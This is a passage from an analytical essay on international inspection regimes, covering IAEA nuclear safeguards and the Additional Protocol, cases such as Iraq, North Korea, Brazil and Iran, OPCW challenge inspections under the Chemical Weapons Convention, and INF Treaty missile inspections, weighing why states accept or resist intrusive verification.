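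The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make a first bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. The 8-kilogram figure for plutonium is twice what Fetter assumed for one bomb, and critics have long called it too high.

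Powders and liquids are harder to account for than fuel rods, which inspectors can simply count. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel. A 1 per cent error in measuring that much plutonium would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals, which can show that somebody moved material even when the loss is too small to detect by measurement.

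The IAEA also sets itself deadlines based on how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon. It aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

Routine inspectors may go only to "strategic points", which are agreed places in declared plants where they can measure or watch the material. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries wanted this limit to protect their commercial secrets. An inspector checking fuel in one building had no routine right to look inside the building next door. If the IAEA thought a state's information was inadequate, it could request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it hardly used that power for twenty years.

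### What nuclear-armed states offer

The NPT does not require the United States, Russia, Britain, France or China to accept any safeguards. In the 1960s other industrial countries complained that inspection would put their companies at a disadvantage, and the United States and Britain responded in 1967 by offering to open civilian plants to inspectors. All five now have "voluntary offer" agreements, under which each government lists the plants the IAEA may inspect and can remove them.

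These inspections reveal almost nothing about the five countries' weapons programmes. Allen, Dreicer and colleagues (2015) point out in *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* that a state that may legally make bomb material in military plants has no reason to divert it from a civilian one. They suggest that inspectors might not need to spend any effort on such a state's civilian plants.

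The voluntary offers therefore fit the low-stakes view well, but the obligations of other states are evidence against it. For a country with no military plants, diverting material from a civilian plant might be the easiest way to get a bomb, yet it has agreed to let inspectors check for such diversion.

### Iraq, North Korea and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had a standard safeguards agreement throughout the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared fuel in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors working under a UN mandate discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium in secret, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq's records were accurate for the material it had declared but omitted the rest.

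North Korea's agreement took effect in 1992. The government declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors could test this claim because separated plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium, and the proportion of americium indicates when the separation took place. Their samples suggested several separations over several years. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste.

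In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme, and in March it announced it would leave the NPT. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

North Korea's refusal fits the low-stakes view better than most cases in this field, because it kept inspectors out when they were close to proving a serious violation. It cited military secrecy, which may have been partly sincere, but secrecy about a military base does not explain why the plutonium samples had already contradicted its declaration.

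NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, traces the Additional Protocol of 1997 to these two cases and to South Africa's admission that it had secretly built bombs. A state can adopt the protocol in addition to its standard safeguards agreement. States that do must also declare uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. The protocol also gives inspectors new rights of access.

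| Place | Minimum notice | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any building on a nuclear site where inspectors are already working | Two hours, or less in exceptional cases | The IAEA wants to rule out undeclared material or activities |
| Other declared places, such as a mine or a centrifuge workshop | 24 hours | For mines, the same reason; for workshops, a question or inconsistency in the state's declaration |
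| Any other place the IAEA names | 24 hours | Inspectors start with environmental samples, and may look around and measure radiation if the samples leave the question open; a state that cannot let them in must try to satisfy the IAEA nearby or by other means |

The protocol gives inspectors much less than access anywhere at any time, and it also allows managed access, to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons. Environmental sampling makes that compromise easier. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The particles can reveal how highly someone enriched uranium in a room even if the inspector never saw the machines.

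The IAEA (2025) counted 144 states with a protocol in force in June 2025, of which 138 also had a standard agreement. In June 2026 the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, said that the IAEA had drawn its "broader conclusion" for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63. The broader conclusion means that the IAEA found no diversion of declared nuclear material and no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the country.

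Adopting the protocol is voluntary, and some states have declined on principle. Egypt objects to accepting more inspection while Israel has nuclear weapons and remains outside the NPT. Brazil opposes making a voluntary measure the standard for everyone, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a website backed by Hiroshima Prefecture. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy also ruled out further obligations until the nuclear-armed states made progress on disarmament.

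### Brazil's covered centrifuges

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open a uranium enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. The plant would spin uranium gas in centrifuges to make fuel for power stations, but the same kind of machine can make material for a bomb with more rounds of enrichment. The Brazilian navy had developed the centrifuges, and the government hid them behind panels, saying that it had to protect a valuable design.

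Inspectors can do much of their work at an enrichment plant without seeing a centrifuge, by checking that as much uranium-235 leaves as enters. Suppose 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium go in, containing 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. If 111 kilograms of reactor fuel come out at 4 per cent uranium-235, along with 889 kilograms of waste at 0.3 per cent, the fuel contains 4.4 kilograms of uranium-235 and the waste 2.7, which add up to the original 7.1. If the operator had secretly removed a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, 0.9 kilograms of uranium-235 would be missing.

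But the operator could also feed in undeclared uranium and remove the product through a hidden pipe, and the declared figures would still balance. Inspectors therefore needed to know that no extra pipes led into or out of the machines. In late 2004, Brazil and the IAEA reached a compromise that let inspectors see the pipes, valves and connections while the centrifuges stayed covered.

The compromise let inspectors answer the main question about compliance, but it kept them from seeing the centrifuges. A look at them would have helped inspectors estimate how much enrichment the plant could do, and so how quickly it could make bomb material if Brazil changed its mind. It might also have revealed where the design came from. Some outside analysts suspected that Brazil had borrowed from a European design, which would have been another reason to hide it.

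This case is hard to explain on the low-stakes view. Brazil had given up a secret military programme by the early 1990s, its rivalry with Argentina had faded, and few governments thought it was about to build a bomb. It still refused to show inspectors its centrifuges. The simpler explanation for hiding the rotors while showing the pipes is that Brazil was protecting a commercial secret, though a supporter of the low-stakes view could argue that it wanted to keep the option of building a bomb.

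### Iran's 24-day procedure

Iran has had a standard agreement since 1974, and it applied the Additional Protocol without ratifying it from 2003 to 2006. It applied the protocol again from January 2016 under its 2015 nuclear deal with six powers and the EU. In return for sanctions relief, Iran agreed to limit enrichment and accept monitoring that went beyond the protocol, including surveillance of the workshops that made its centrifuges.

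The deal also set a deadline for resolving disputes about undeclared sites, which the protocol alone does not. If Iran's explanation of a suspicious site did not satisfy the IAEA, the agency could request access, and the two had 14 days to agree. After that, a commission of the deal's eight parties had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three days to do it. Five votes were enough, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

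Whether 24 days was too long depended on the violation. Uranium particles are hard to clean from a building, so Iran would probably have struggled to hide an enrichment plant in that time, but it might have managed to clear out a room used for computer work on a bomb design. Negotiators also set the deal's limits on enrichment so that Iran would need at least 12 months to make enough material for one weapon (Hiroshima Prefecture, 2026). A delay of 24 days would have used up only a small part of the time other governments had to respond.

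The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began exceeding the enrichment limits in 2019, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the protocol. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, but they lost access to the centrifuge workshops and to undeclared sites. Iran also stopped applying a rule that requires a state to report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. The older version of the rule required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

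By July 2024, according to the US Secretary of State, Iran needed only one or two weeks to make enough material for a bomb. The IAEA's standard monthly inspections could have come too late to give a warning, even with full access. Inspectors also had less access than before, which weakened verification further.

### War and the missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

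In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures to resume inspections. Iran ended the agreement in November, on the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution demanding information. Newsday reported that by February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged plant at least once, except an unfinished power station. It had not let them into the bombed sites.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, in June and September. It runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

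The main worry is Iran's uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts the amount at 440.9 kilograms just before the first attacks. At 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. In February 2026 the agency reported that satellite images showed regular traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium.

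The IAEA's latest report, from 13 November 2026, contains no new measurement of the uranium. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to Stephanie Liechtenstein's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), but they have not checked it for 17 months. The agency is also "increasingly concerned" about the new Isfahan plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether the plant contains nuclear material.

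Iran denies that it is refusing inspections. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, its ambassador, Najafi (2026), argued that the attacks had made safe access impossible, that treaty law excuses a state from obligations it cannot perform, and that the IAEA had stopped inspecting first. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November. Najafi replied that they were blaming the victim.

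Safety is a real concern, but it explains only part of Iran's behaviour. Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April 2026 and still admitted inspectors there in June. Before the second war, the IAEA had offered to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran instead of at the plant, and Iran did not take up the offer.

Iran's fear of disclosure explains more. An accurate account of where its uranium is would help the United States and Israel decide what to bomb next, and the IAEA cannot promise that they will not attack. Iran has also complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and demanded that the agency keep what it learns confidential. This risk is close to the problem in Coe and Vaynman's model.

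A state tempted to cheat would restrict access to the same sites, though, because the uranium that Iran would most want to hide from bombers is also the uranium it would need for a bomb. Iran's willingness to open Bushehr also fits both explanations, since the site offers little opportunity for cheating and has few secrets.

Iran's 2021 cuts to inspectors' access are more informative because they came before the bombing. Iran had granted access in exchange for sanctions relief, and it withdrew some of that access after the relief ended. The deal had become worth much less to Iran, which is enough to explain the change without a new plan to build a bomb or a new fear of spies.

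### Why the others agreed

Safeguards place almost no burden on many countries, because they have little or no nuclear material and a special protocol for small quantities exempts them from most routine inspection. Hiroshima Prefecture counts 86 countries with the current version of that protocol alone. Their agreements are poor evidence of what a state will tolerate, so the test has to focus on countries that could plausibly build a bomb or have shown some interest in one.

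| State | Standard agreement in force | Additional Protocol in force | Interest in nuclear weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 1977 | 1999 | In 2025 a senior official said, as a personal view, that Japan should have them |
| South Korea | 1975 | 2004 | In 2025 the foreign minister said they were "not off the table" |
| South Africa | 1991 | 2002 | Built six bombs and dismantled them |
| Brazil | 1994 | No | Had a secret military programme until about 1990 |
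| Saudi Arabia | 2009 | No | In 2023 the crown prince said it would need them if Iran got them |
| Iran | 1974 | No, but applied it in 2003–2006 and 2016–2021 | Had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to the IAEA |

Japan and South Korea are the hardest cases for the low-stakes view. Both face a nuclear-armed North Korea and have the industry to build weapons quickly, yet both accept the protocol. The protocol has also caused South Korea some embarrassment. While preparing its first declaration in 2004, the government disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier.

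A supporter of the low-stakes view would answer that American protection makes a bomb less valuable to both countries, and that they would risk losing that protection if they built one. This is plausible. But if the two countries accept intrusive inspections because they have little temptation to cheat, they should start to restrict inspectors as they lose confidence in the United States. South Korean politicians have talked more openly about nuclear weapons in recent years, yet the country still applies the protocol in full. This is only weak evidence against the low-stakes view, because talking about a weapon is very different from deciding to build one.

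The wish to reassure neighbours explains Argentina and Brazil better. Both had secret enrichment programmes under military rule. In the late 1980s their civilian presidents visited each other's plants, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency whose inspectors check both. According to Hiroshima Prefecture, the agency has carried out more than 3,600 inspections, including more than 350 unannounced ones. Brazil has therefore accepted frequent visits by inspectors from its former rival while refusing the IAEA's protocol. The temptation to cheat would be the same whichever inspectors came, so it does not explain that combination alone. But the visits began after relations had improved, so the two countries may have been easy to reassure.

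Stronger states have also pressured others to accept safeguards. The United States pushed South Korea to join the NPT in 1975 and to give up buying a French plant for separating plutonium. Australia sells uranium to states without nuclear weapons only if they have the protocol. In 2011 the main nuclear exporters made the protocol a condition for buying enrichment technology, but they accepted a regional inspection arrangement in the meantime, which suited Argentina and Brazil. Pressure evidently works less well on a country that already has its own technology and uranium.

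Syria is a useful comparison because its government changed. Bashar al-Assad's government obstructed an IAEA investigation for years after Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007. Since Assad fell in December 2024, the new government has taken "significant steps" to help resolve the case, according to *Syria*, a British statement to the IAEA's board (Farrey, 2026). The new leaders had no violation of their own to hide and wanted sanctions lifted, so low temptation to cheat and outside pressure could both explain their cooperation. Fear that inspections would help an attacker explains the change less well, because Israel continued to bomb Syria after Assad fell, although a site bombed in 2007 may have had few military secrets left.

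So many states probably signed the standard agreement because they had little temptation to cheat, but that does not explain where inspection was most intrusive. Iran accepted closer monitoring than any other government that had not first lost a war or given up its programme, yet other governments suspected it of wanting a bomb more than they suspected almost any other member of the NPT. Iran agreed to the monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief and allowed it in full for about five years.

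## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Most nuclear inspections take place at sites that a government has declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in effect since 1997, gives its members a much broader right. A member that suspects another of cheating can have international inspectors sent anywhere on the other's territory, and the accused government may not refuse. No member had used this right by February 2021, as Masterson noted in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use* (2021), even though members had repeatedly accused each other of serious violations.

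### From "any time, any place" to managed access

In 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented an American draft of the convention in Geneva. Its main provision was inspection at any time and place, with no right of refusal. Smithson's 1999 essay *Still Rudderless* calls this "nothing short of revolutionary", because the superpowers had not yet carried out even routine inspections of each other's weapons. Moscow had resisted much milder proposals for decades, so Washington could offer to open every American site with little risk that inspectors would come.

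In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted challenge inspections without a right of refusal. The American government now had to think about what inspectors might learn at its own weapons laboratories and intelligence sites, and it became less willing to accept such inspections, as it also did with missile inspections. In the summer of 1991 it joined Australia, Britain and Japan in proposing that an inspected state could offer less than full access if it answered the inspectors' questions in some other way.

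This retreat fits poorly with the low-stakes view, because the United States wanted inspectors to see less even as it was losing interest in chemical weapons and had less reason to cheat. In May 1991 Bush, by then president, had promised to give up any use of chemical weapons, even in retaliation, once the convention took effect. The disclosure view explains the retreat easily, since the secrets at risk had nothing to do with chemical weapons. But the 1984 offer is weak evidence of what Washington would have accepted, so its tolerance for inspections may not have fallen at all.

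Britain staged trial inspections at its own government sites to test whether a government could satisfy inspectors without giving up its secrets. John Walker, a Foreign Office expert, described the results at a workshop recorded in Tucker's *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002). The main lesson was that "no building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided", as long as the staff prepare carefully. Inspectors who received too much help began to suspect that their hosts were leading them. Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States also ran trials. All of them used small teams of about ten people, and the hosts had volunteered. The trials are therefore better evidence that an honest government can protect its secrets than that inspectors would catch a dishonest one.

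The convention's final text keeps the right to inspect anywhere but allows managed access, provided the inspected state makes every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

### From the request to the factory door

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under Article IX, an accusing government sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and to its Executive Council of 41 member governments. The request must identify the site and the suspected violation, and include the information that raised the suspicion.

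The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention. Three-quarters of all its members, or 31, must vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. An inspection therefore goes ahead if at least 11 of the 41 members vote against stopping it, abstain or are barred from voting. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) explains that on other matters of substance, by contrast, the council can take a decision only if two-thirds of its members, or 28, vote for it.

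No inspector may be a citizen of the accusing or the accused state. The accusing state may send an observer, and if the accused state turns the observer away, the final report must record the refusal. The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the deadlines for an undeclared site.

| Time | What the accused state must do |
| --- | --- |
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | Receives the request, including the location |
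| 12 hours after landing | Start recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after landing | Accept the boundary the accuser has drawn around the site, or propose another |
| 36 hours after landing | Bring the team to the boundary |
| 108 hours after landing | Let the team inside |

The accused state has 36 hours to get inspectors to the site, and the two sides then have 72 hours to negotiate its boundary. If they still disagree, the boundary proposed by the accused state becomes final. With the 12 hours' notice included, a government can keep inspectors out of an undeclared building for five days. The Additional Protocol for nuclear safeguards requires only 24 hours' notice at such places, though it gives a state more room to offer alternatives to access. The 2015 Iran deal allowed a state to delay access for 24 days.

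In the negotiation, an accused state can propose a larger area than the one requested but not a smaller one, because its boundary must contain the whole requested area. A larger area keeps the team further from the suspicious building and adds places to search. While the talks continue, inspectors may check departing vehicles and take air and soil samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. They may not search people or private cars.

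A violator would need the most time to hide a production plant, which may leave chemical traces in drains and walls, and less time to hide a few crates. The accused state does not have to record traffic leaving the site until 12 hours after the team lands, so a full day can pass between the notice and the first record of what has left. During that day, outsiders would have only their own satellites and informants.

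### Behind the covers

Once inside, the team negotiates access to each room or building. The accused state may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to testing for chemicals on the convention's lists and their breakdown products. It may ask the inspectors to choose only some of the buildings to inspect. If one of a site's 20 buildings hides a violation, inspectors who choose five at random have a 25 per cent chance of including it.

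A state that limits access must try to resolve the suspicion in another way, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector view a room from the doorway. It has a right to protect national security, but not to use that right to hide a violation, and inspectors with such limited access may be unable to tell which it is doing. Their main remedy is to report how much access they received and whether it was enough to do their job.

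The inspection may last 84 hours, unless the accused state agrees to more. The inspectors submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their headquarters and show the accused state a draft of the final report within 20 days. That state can ask them to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The council then considers whether a violation took place and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay some of the costs.

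The rules for challenge inspections address several problems that damaged UNSCOM in Iraq. The accusing state's own experts cannot join the team, and the team may not keep irrelevant material. An inspected state still has to trust the OPCW to enforce the rules, but it takes a smaller risk than Iraq did.

### What Congress added in 1998

The United States joined the convention in April 1997, and in October 1998 Congress passed the law to implement it. The US Code's *National security exception* (2019) lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility after deciding that it could endanger national security. The convention contains no such right, so a president who used this power would break the treaty.

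The law also forbids inspectors to send samples out of the country for analysis. To protect commercial secrets, OPCW members had deliberately limited the inspectors' portable equipment to recognising only chemicals relevant to the convention, but this means a puzzling sample may need full analysis in an independent laboratory. The Arms Control Association's *Recharging the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that laboratory analysis had exposed Iraq's long-denied work on weapons filled with the nerve agent VX.

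A third exemption reduced the number of chemical plants that companies had to declare. Governments had informally agreed to exempt mixtures containing less than 30 per cent of certain chemicals, and the American law raised that threshold to 80 per cent. The US Code's *Warrants* section separately requires a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection if consent is withheld. This requirement is easier to reconcile with the convention, which lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches.

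The people responsible for the secrets had not asked for the exemptions. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, a 1998 article in Issues in Science and Technology in which Smithson opposed the exemptions, reports that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the convention's inspection terms. Some members of Congress still thought the terms too dangerous. So although the exemptions look like evidence for the disclosure view, their history supports the view that domestic politics sets the standard. It also suggests that a safer inspection method will not necessarily satisfy legislators.

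Some Clinton administration officials played down the president's new power as standard wording that nobody would use. But by 2004, according to the Arms Control Association, Russia, China, India and even some American allies had threatened to copy the exemptions.

### Thousands of visits to declared sites

Members have accepted routine inspection on a large scale. By February 2004 the OPCW had carried out 524 inspections at industrial plants, 220 at chemical weapons stores and almost 300 at weapons factories. Routine inspections had reached 6,600 by October 2017, according to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. By early 2021 members had destroyed more than 98 per cent of the world's chemical weapons stocks under inspection, and the United States finished destroying its own in 2023.

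Trapp explains that the bookkeeping used in nuclear safeguards does not suit most of the chemical industry. Inspectors can count shells in a bunker, but at an ordinary plant they have to rely on something closer to spot checks. Routine inspection also depends on what governments declare. A state could declare most of its weapons, let inspectors watch their destruction and keep the rest somewhere else. Challenge inspections were meant to catch this kind of violation.

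The United States resisted even routine inspections, though it had little reason to cheat. It was destroying its chemical weapons and had given up any plan to use them, yet Smithson reports that it consistently received the lowest of the inspectors' three grades for cooperation. When inspectors on an early visit brought the wrong electrical adapter, their American escorts wouldn't lend them the right one or let them buy it at a nearby shop.

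In a more serious dispute, American officials would not let inspectors weigh large containers of chemical agent. They cited safety, but admitted in private that weighing would reveal errors in the American declaration, which listed the containers' nominal contents, not their actual contents. They were trying to avoid embarrassment, much as the Soviet armed forces had when they hid waste and incompetence before the INF Treaty. Russia and South Korea later gave almost the same reasons as the United States for limiting the sampling of their own munitions.

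### Accusations against Iran, Syria and Russia

In 2000 the United States accused Iran of still producing chemical weapons and of holding several thousand tons of chemical agent. Iran denied the accusations. The United States never asked for a challenge inspection. Yet in January 2002 a senior US official, John Bolton, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that such inspections might sometimes be the best way to settle a dispute. Cuba accused the United States of breaking the convention at its base in Guantanamo Bay, but did not ask for an inspection either.

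Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus killed many civilians. It gave up the weapons it declared, but its forces kept using sarin and chlorine. In 2016 the OPCW's council ordered inspections at several Syrian sites. Caves and Carus (2022), in *Controlling Chemical Weapons in the New International Order*, give the vote as 28 to 4, with nine abstentions, which was the minimum needed to pass.

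The OPCW told Syria on 19 January 2017 that inspectors would visit the Barzah research centre near Damascus ten days later. Syria asked for a delay, citing security, and the inspectors did not get in until 25 February. They did not see every area, and neither this visit nor another in November produced evidence of a violation. In April 2018, a week after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people, the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites, including Barzah, where they fired 76 missiles.

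Greengarden argues that the three governments should have asked for a challenge inspection instead. If Syria had obeyed the rules, inspectors would have entered within days instead of five weeks, and they could have monitored the exits. But Greengarden thinks Syria might have refused to let them in.

The accusations against Russia concerned attempted murders. In 2018 somebody used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. Two years later the opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with another Novichok in Russia. Russia denied involvement in both cases. After the attack on Navalny, 45 members sent Russia written questions under the consultation rules in Article IX. Russia did not answer them directly, according to Caves and Carus, but none of the 45 members asked for a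 challenge inspection.

### Why the accusers held back

Nobody asked for an inspection, and an accused state's fear for its secrets cannot directly explain why. The accusers also had secrets to protect, and a request has to include the information behind it. Tucker suggested that the United States may not have wanted to reveal how it knew about Iran's weapons. This is plausible for Iran but not for Syria, where victims had posted thousands of videos of the attacks. The United States also revealed which Syrian sites it suspected when it bombed them.

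Fear of an inconclusive result explains more of the cases. Tucker thought that inspectors were unlikely to find anything as clear as a filled shell, and that a failed first inspection could weaken the whole convention. If an accuser is 80 per cent sure that a site hides a violation, and inspectors would find proof of a real violation half the time, the chance that they find proof is 40 per cent. If they find nothing, the accuser should still put the chance of a violation at 67 per cent, but the accused government can say publicly that inspectors have cleared it.

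Chlorine makes this problem worse, because a state may legally keep it for industry and water treatment. Inspectors who found chlorine cylinders at Barzah would still have had to connect them to an attack. A murder with Novichok takes so little of the agent that an accuser might not know which building in Russia to ask to inspect.

Practical difficulties could also spoil an inspection. The hypothetical scenario at Tucker's workshop involved a 700-acre chemical complex that needed 30 inspectors, but the only two airlines flying there had room for ten people per flight. The OPCW also had no separate budget for such an inspection, so it would have had to cut routine visits to pay for it.

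Accusers might also expect the accused state to retaliate with a request of its own. Greengarden thinks the council would block a baseless request from Syria as frivolous, but this is doubtful because blocking it would take 31 votes, and only 28 members voted for the Syrian inspections in 2016. The high threshold stops an accused state's friends from easily blocking a justified request, but it also protects malicious requests. An American president could still refuse the inspectors under the 1998 law, but the United States would then find it much harder to complain when Syria or Iran did the same.

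China, Iran and Russia argue that a member must try every form of consultation before it requests a challenge inspection. The European Union disagrees, because the convention says only that members "should, whenever possible" consult first, and negotiators replaced a stricter "shall" with those words. The accuser probably has the better legal case, but it would have to argue that case while trying to win support for its accusation.

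Countries accusing Syria and Russia also had other ways to investigate. The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission for Syria in 2014, and a joint investigation with the United Nations began in 2015 to identify those responsible. After Russia vetoed extending it, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 in 2018 to create their own team to do that work. Britain invited inspectors to examine the scene of the Salisbury attack, and German authorities identified the poison used on Navalny after he was flown to Germany for treatment. Investigators could establish what had happened to the victims without entering a Russian laboratory, but they could not determine what either government still had in storage.

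The availability of other tools does little to explain why the United States did not challenge Iran around 2000, since none of these bodies existed yet. Trapp describes a wider preference within the OPCW for settling problems cooperatively, which may have made a formal accusation seem extreme. But that preference suited missing paperwork better than a suspected stockpile of several thousand tons. The fears of exposing sources and of finding nothing are more convincing explanations for Iran. For Syria, the existing investigations, the risk of a clean report and the chance that Syria would refuse outright could each have been enough to prevent a challenge.

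The low-stakes view predicts that states will refuse access when cheating matters a lot. The record does not show that the accused governments would have refused inspectors, because no one requested a challenge inspection. It also does not show that the right to request one was useless, since a government might have given up a secret programme for fear of inspection. In Syria's case, however, Masterson suspects that the lack of any precedent encouraged Assad to think he could keep some weapons without much risk.

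The 193 countries that have joined the convention agreed to unusually intrusive inspections, but agreeing is easier if a government expects that nobody will ever request one. Syria's later behaviour is more direct evidence of what a suspected violator will tolerate. In July 2020 the OPCW's council called for inspections of two sites linked to chemical attacks, and by the following February Syria had not let the inspectors in.

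## Missile inspections from the INF Treaty to New START

Washington and Moscow inspected each other's nuclear missile forces hundreds of times between 1988 and 2020, while no government has used its right to a challenge inspection of chemical weapons. They let their main rival's inspectors visit missile bases, look at covered warheads on missiles ready for launch, and live beside a working missile factory. These inspections are evidence against the view that governments accept inspection only where little is at stake.

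### A demand that Washington expected Moscow to refuse

In 1977 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a missile with a range of 5,000 kilometres, three nuclear warheads and a mobile launcher. NATO responded in 1979 by offering talks and planning to put American missiles in Western Europe. The first American missiles arrived in late 1983. One type, the Pershing II, exposed the Soviet leadership in Moscow to attack with very little warning.

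Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos but could miss mobile launchers, which could move at night. In the first round of talks, in the early 1980s, the United States therefore asked for inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it believed inspectors would "discover the strengths, weaknesses, and vital characteristics of Soviet weapons", in the words of two Soviet participants quoted by Coe and Vaynman.

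The American position was partly for show. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that hawkish governments sometimes have to appear interested in arms control to get Congress to fund new weapons. He gives this as one reason why Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, persuaded President Reagan in 1981 to propose abolishing the missiles. According to *Time*, some hard-liners also saw strict inspection as a way to make Moscow reject a treaty.

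### Gorbachev's reversal

The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in November 1983 and returned in March 1985. Gorbachev at first insisted that any deal on intermediate-range missiles also cover long-range weapons and missile defence. In February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote a memo urging him to drop that condition. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) describes the memo, which based its case mainly on American politics. Yakovlev argued that the Iran arms scandal had weakened Reagan and that only a major Soviet initiative could produce a treaty before he left office. The Politburo agreed the next day.

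In March the United States proposed detailed inspection terms, including short-notice visits to suspect sites. Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz in April that he would accept even more intrusive verification than Washington was ready for. His chief negotiator pointed out that the Americans wanted inspectors only at the gates of missile factories, while the Soviet Union would let them inside.

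The written Soviet offer was less generous. According to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), the draft treaty of 27 April included most of the American measures but left out inspections of suspect sites and the initial check of declared numbers. It went further on some points and would have opened test ranges, American bases in other countries and privately owned factories. Coe and Vaynman think some of the Soviet offers were bluffs, although the papers of a senior adviser, Vitalii Kataev, show that officials were seriously considering factory inspections in 1986.

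Those papers show that Soviet officials were interested in factory inspections about a year before negotiators settled on a method that would protect the factory's secrets. Coe and Vaynman treat the treaty as a case where a safer inspection method made agreement possible. Safer inspection may have made the final terms acceptable, but it does not easily explain why Moscow stopped objecting in principle. Yakovlev's memo was not about inspectors, but the wish it expressed for a quick treaty could explain both changes.

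### Soviet inspectors at the cereal factory

The American proposal for on-site inspections would also have opened American sites to Soviet inspectors. By the summer of 1987 the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies were objecting to it because, Time reported, they feared that Moscow might agree. A Pentagon official said the thought of Soviet inspectors in an American missile plant "drove our people up the wall". Critics nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors demand to see a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections at all.

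In August the United States dropped its demand that inspectors be allowed to go anywhere. Officials explained that Gorbachev had agreed in July to abolish the missiles worldwide, whereas earlier plans would have let each side keep 100 warheads. Their argument was reasonable, because a single sighting of a missile proves a violation under a complete ban, but if each side may keep some missiles, the one sighted might be legal. A complete ban also prohibits the test flights needed to keep a hidden force reliable.

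Wiesner had expected the need for inspection to grow as the number of permitted weapons approached zero. Under the INF Treaty, that need fell, probably because both countries kept thousands of other nuclear warheads, so a few hidden SS-20s would not have been decisive.

The agency's history also gives a less public reason for the retreat. Officials had weighed the benefits of suspect-site inspections against Soviet access to sensitive sites and private property in the United States. Fear of disclosure, rather than a wish to cheat, explains the change of mind, as it does the American retreat on chemical weapons. Nothing in the record suggests that Washington planned to keep forbidden missiles.

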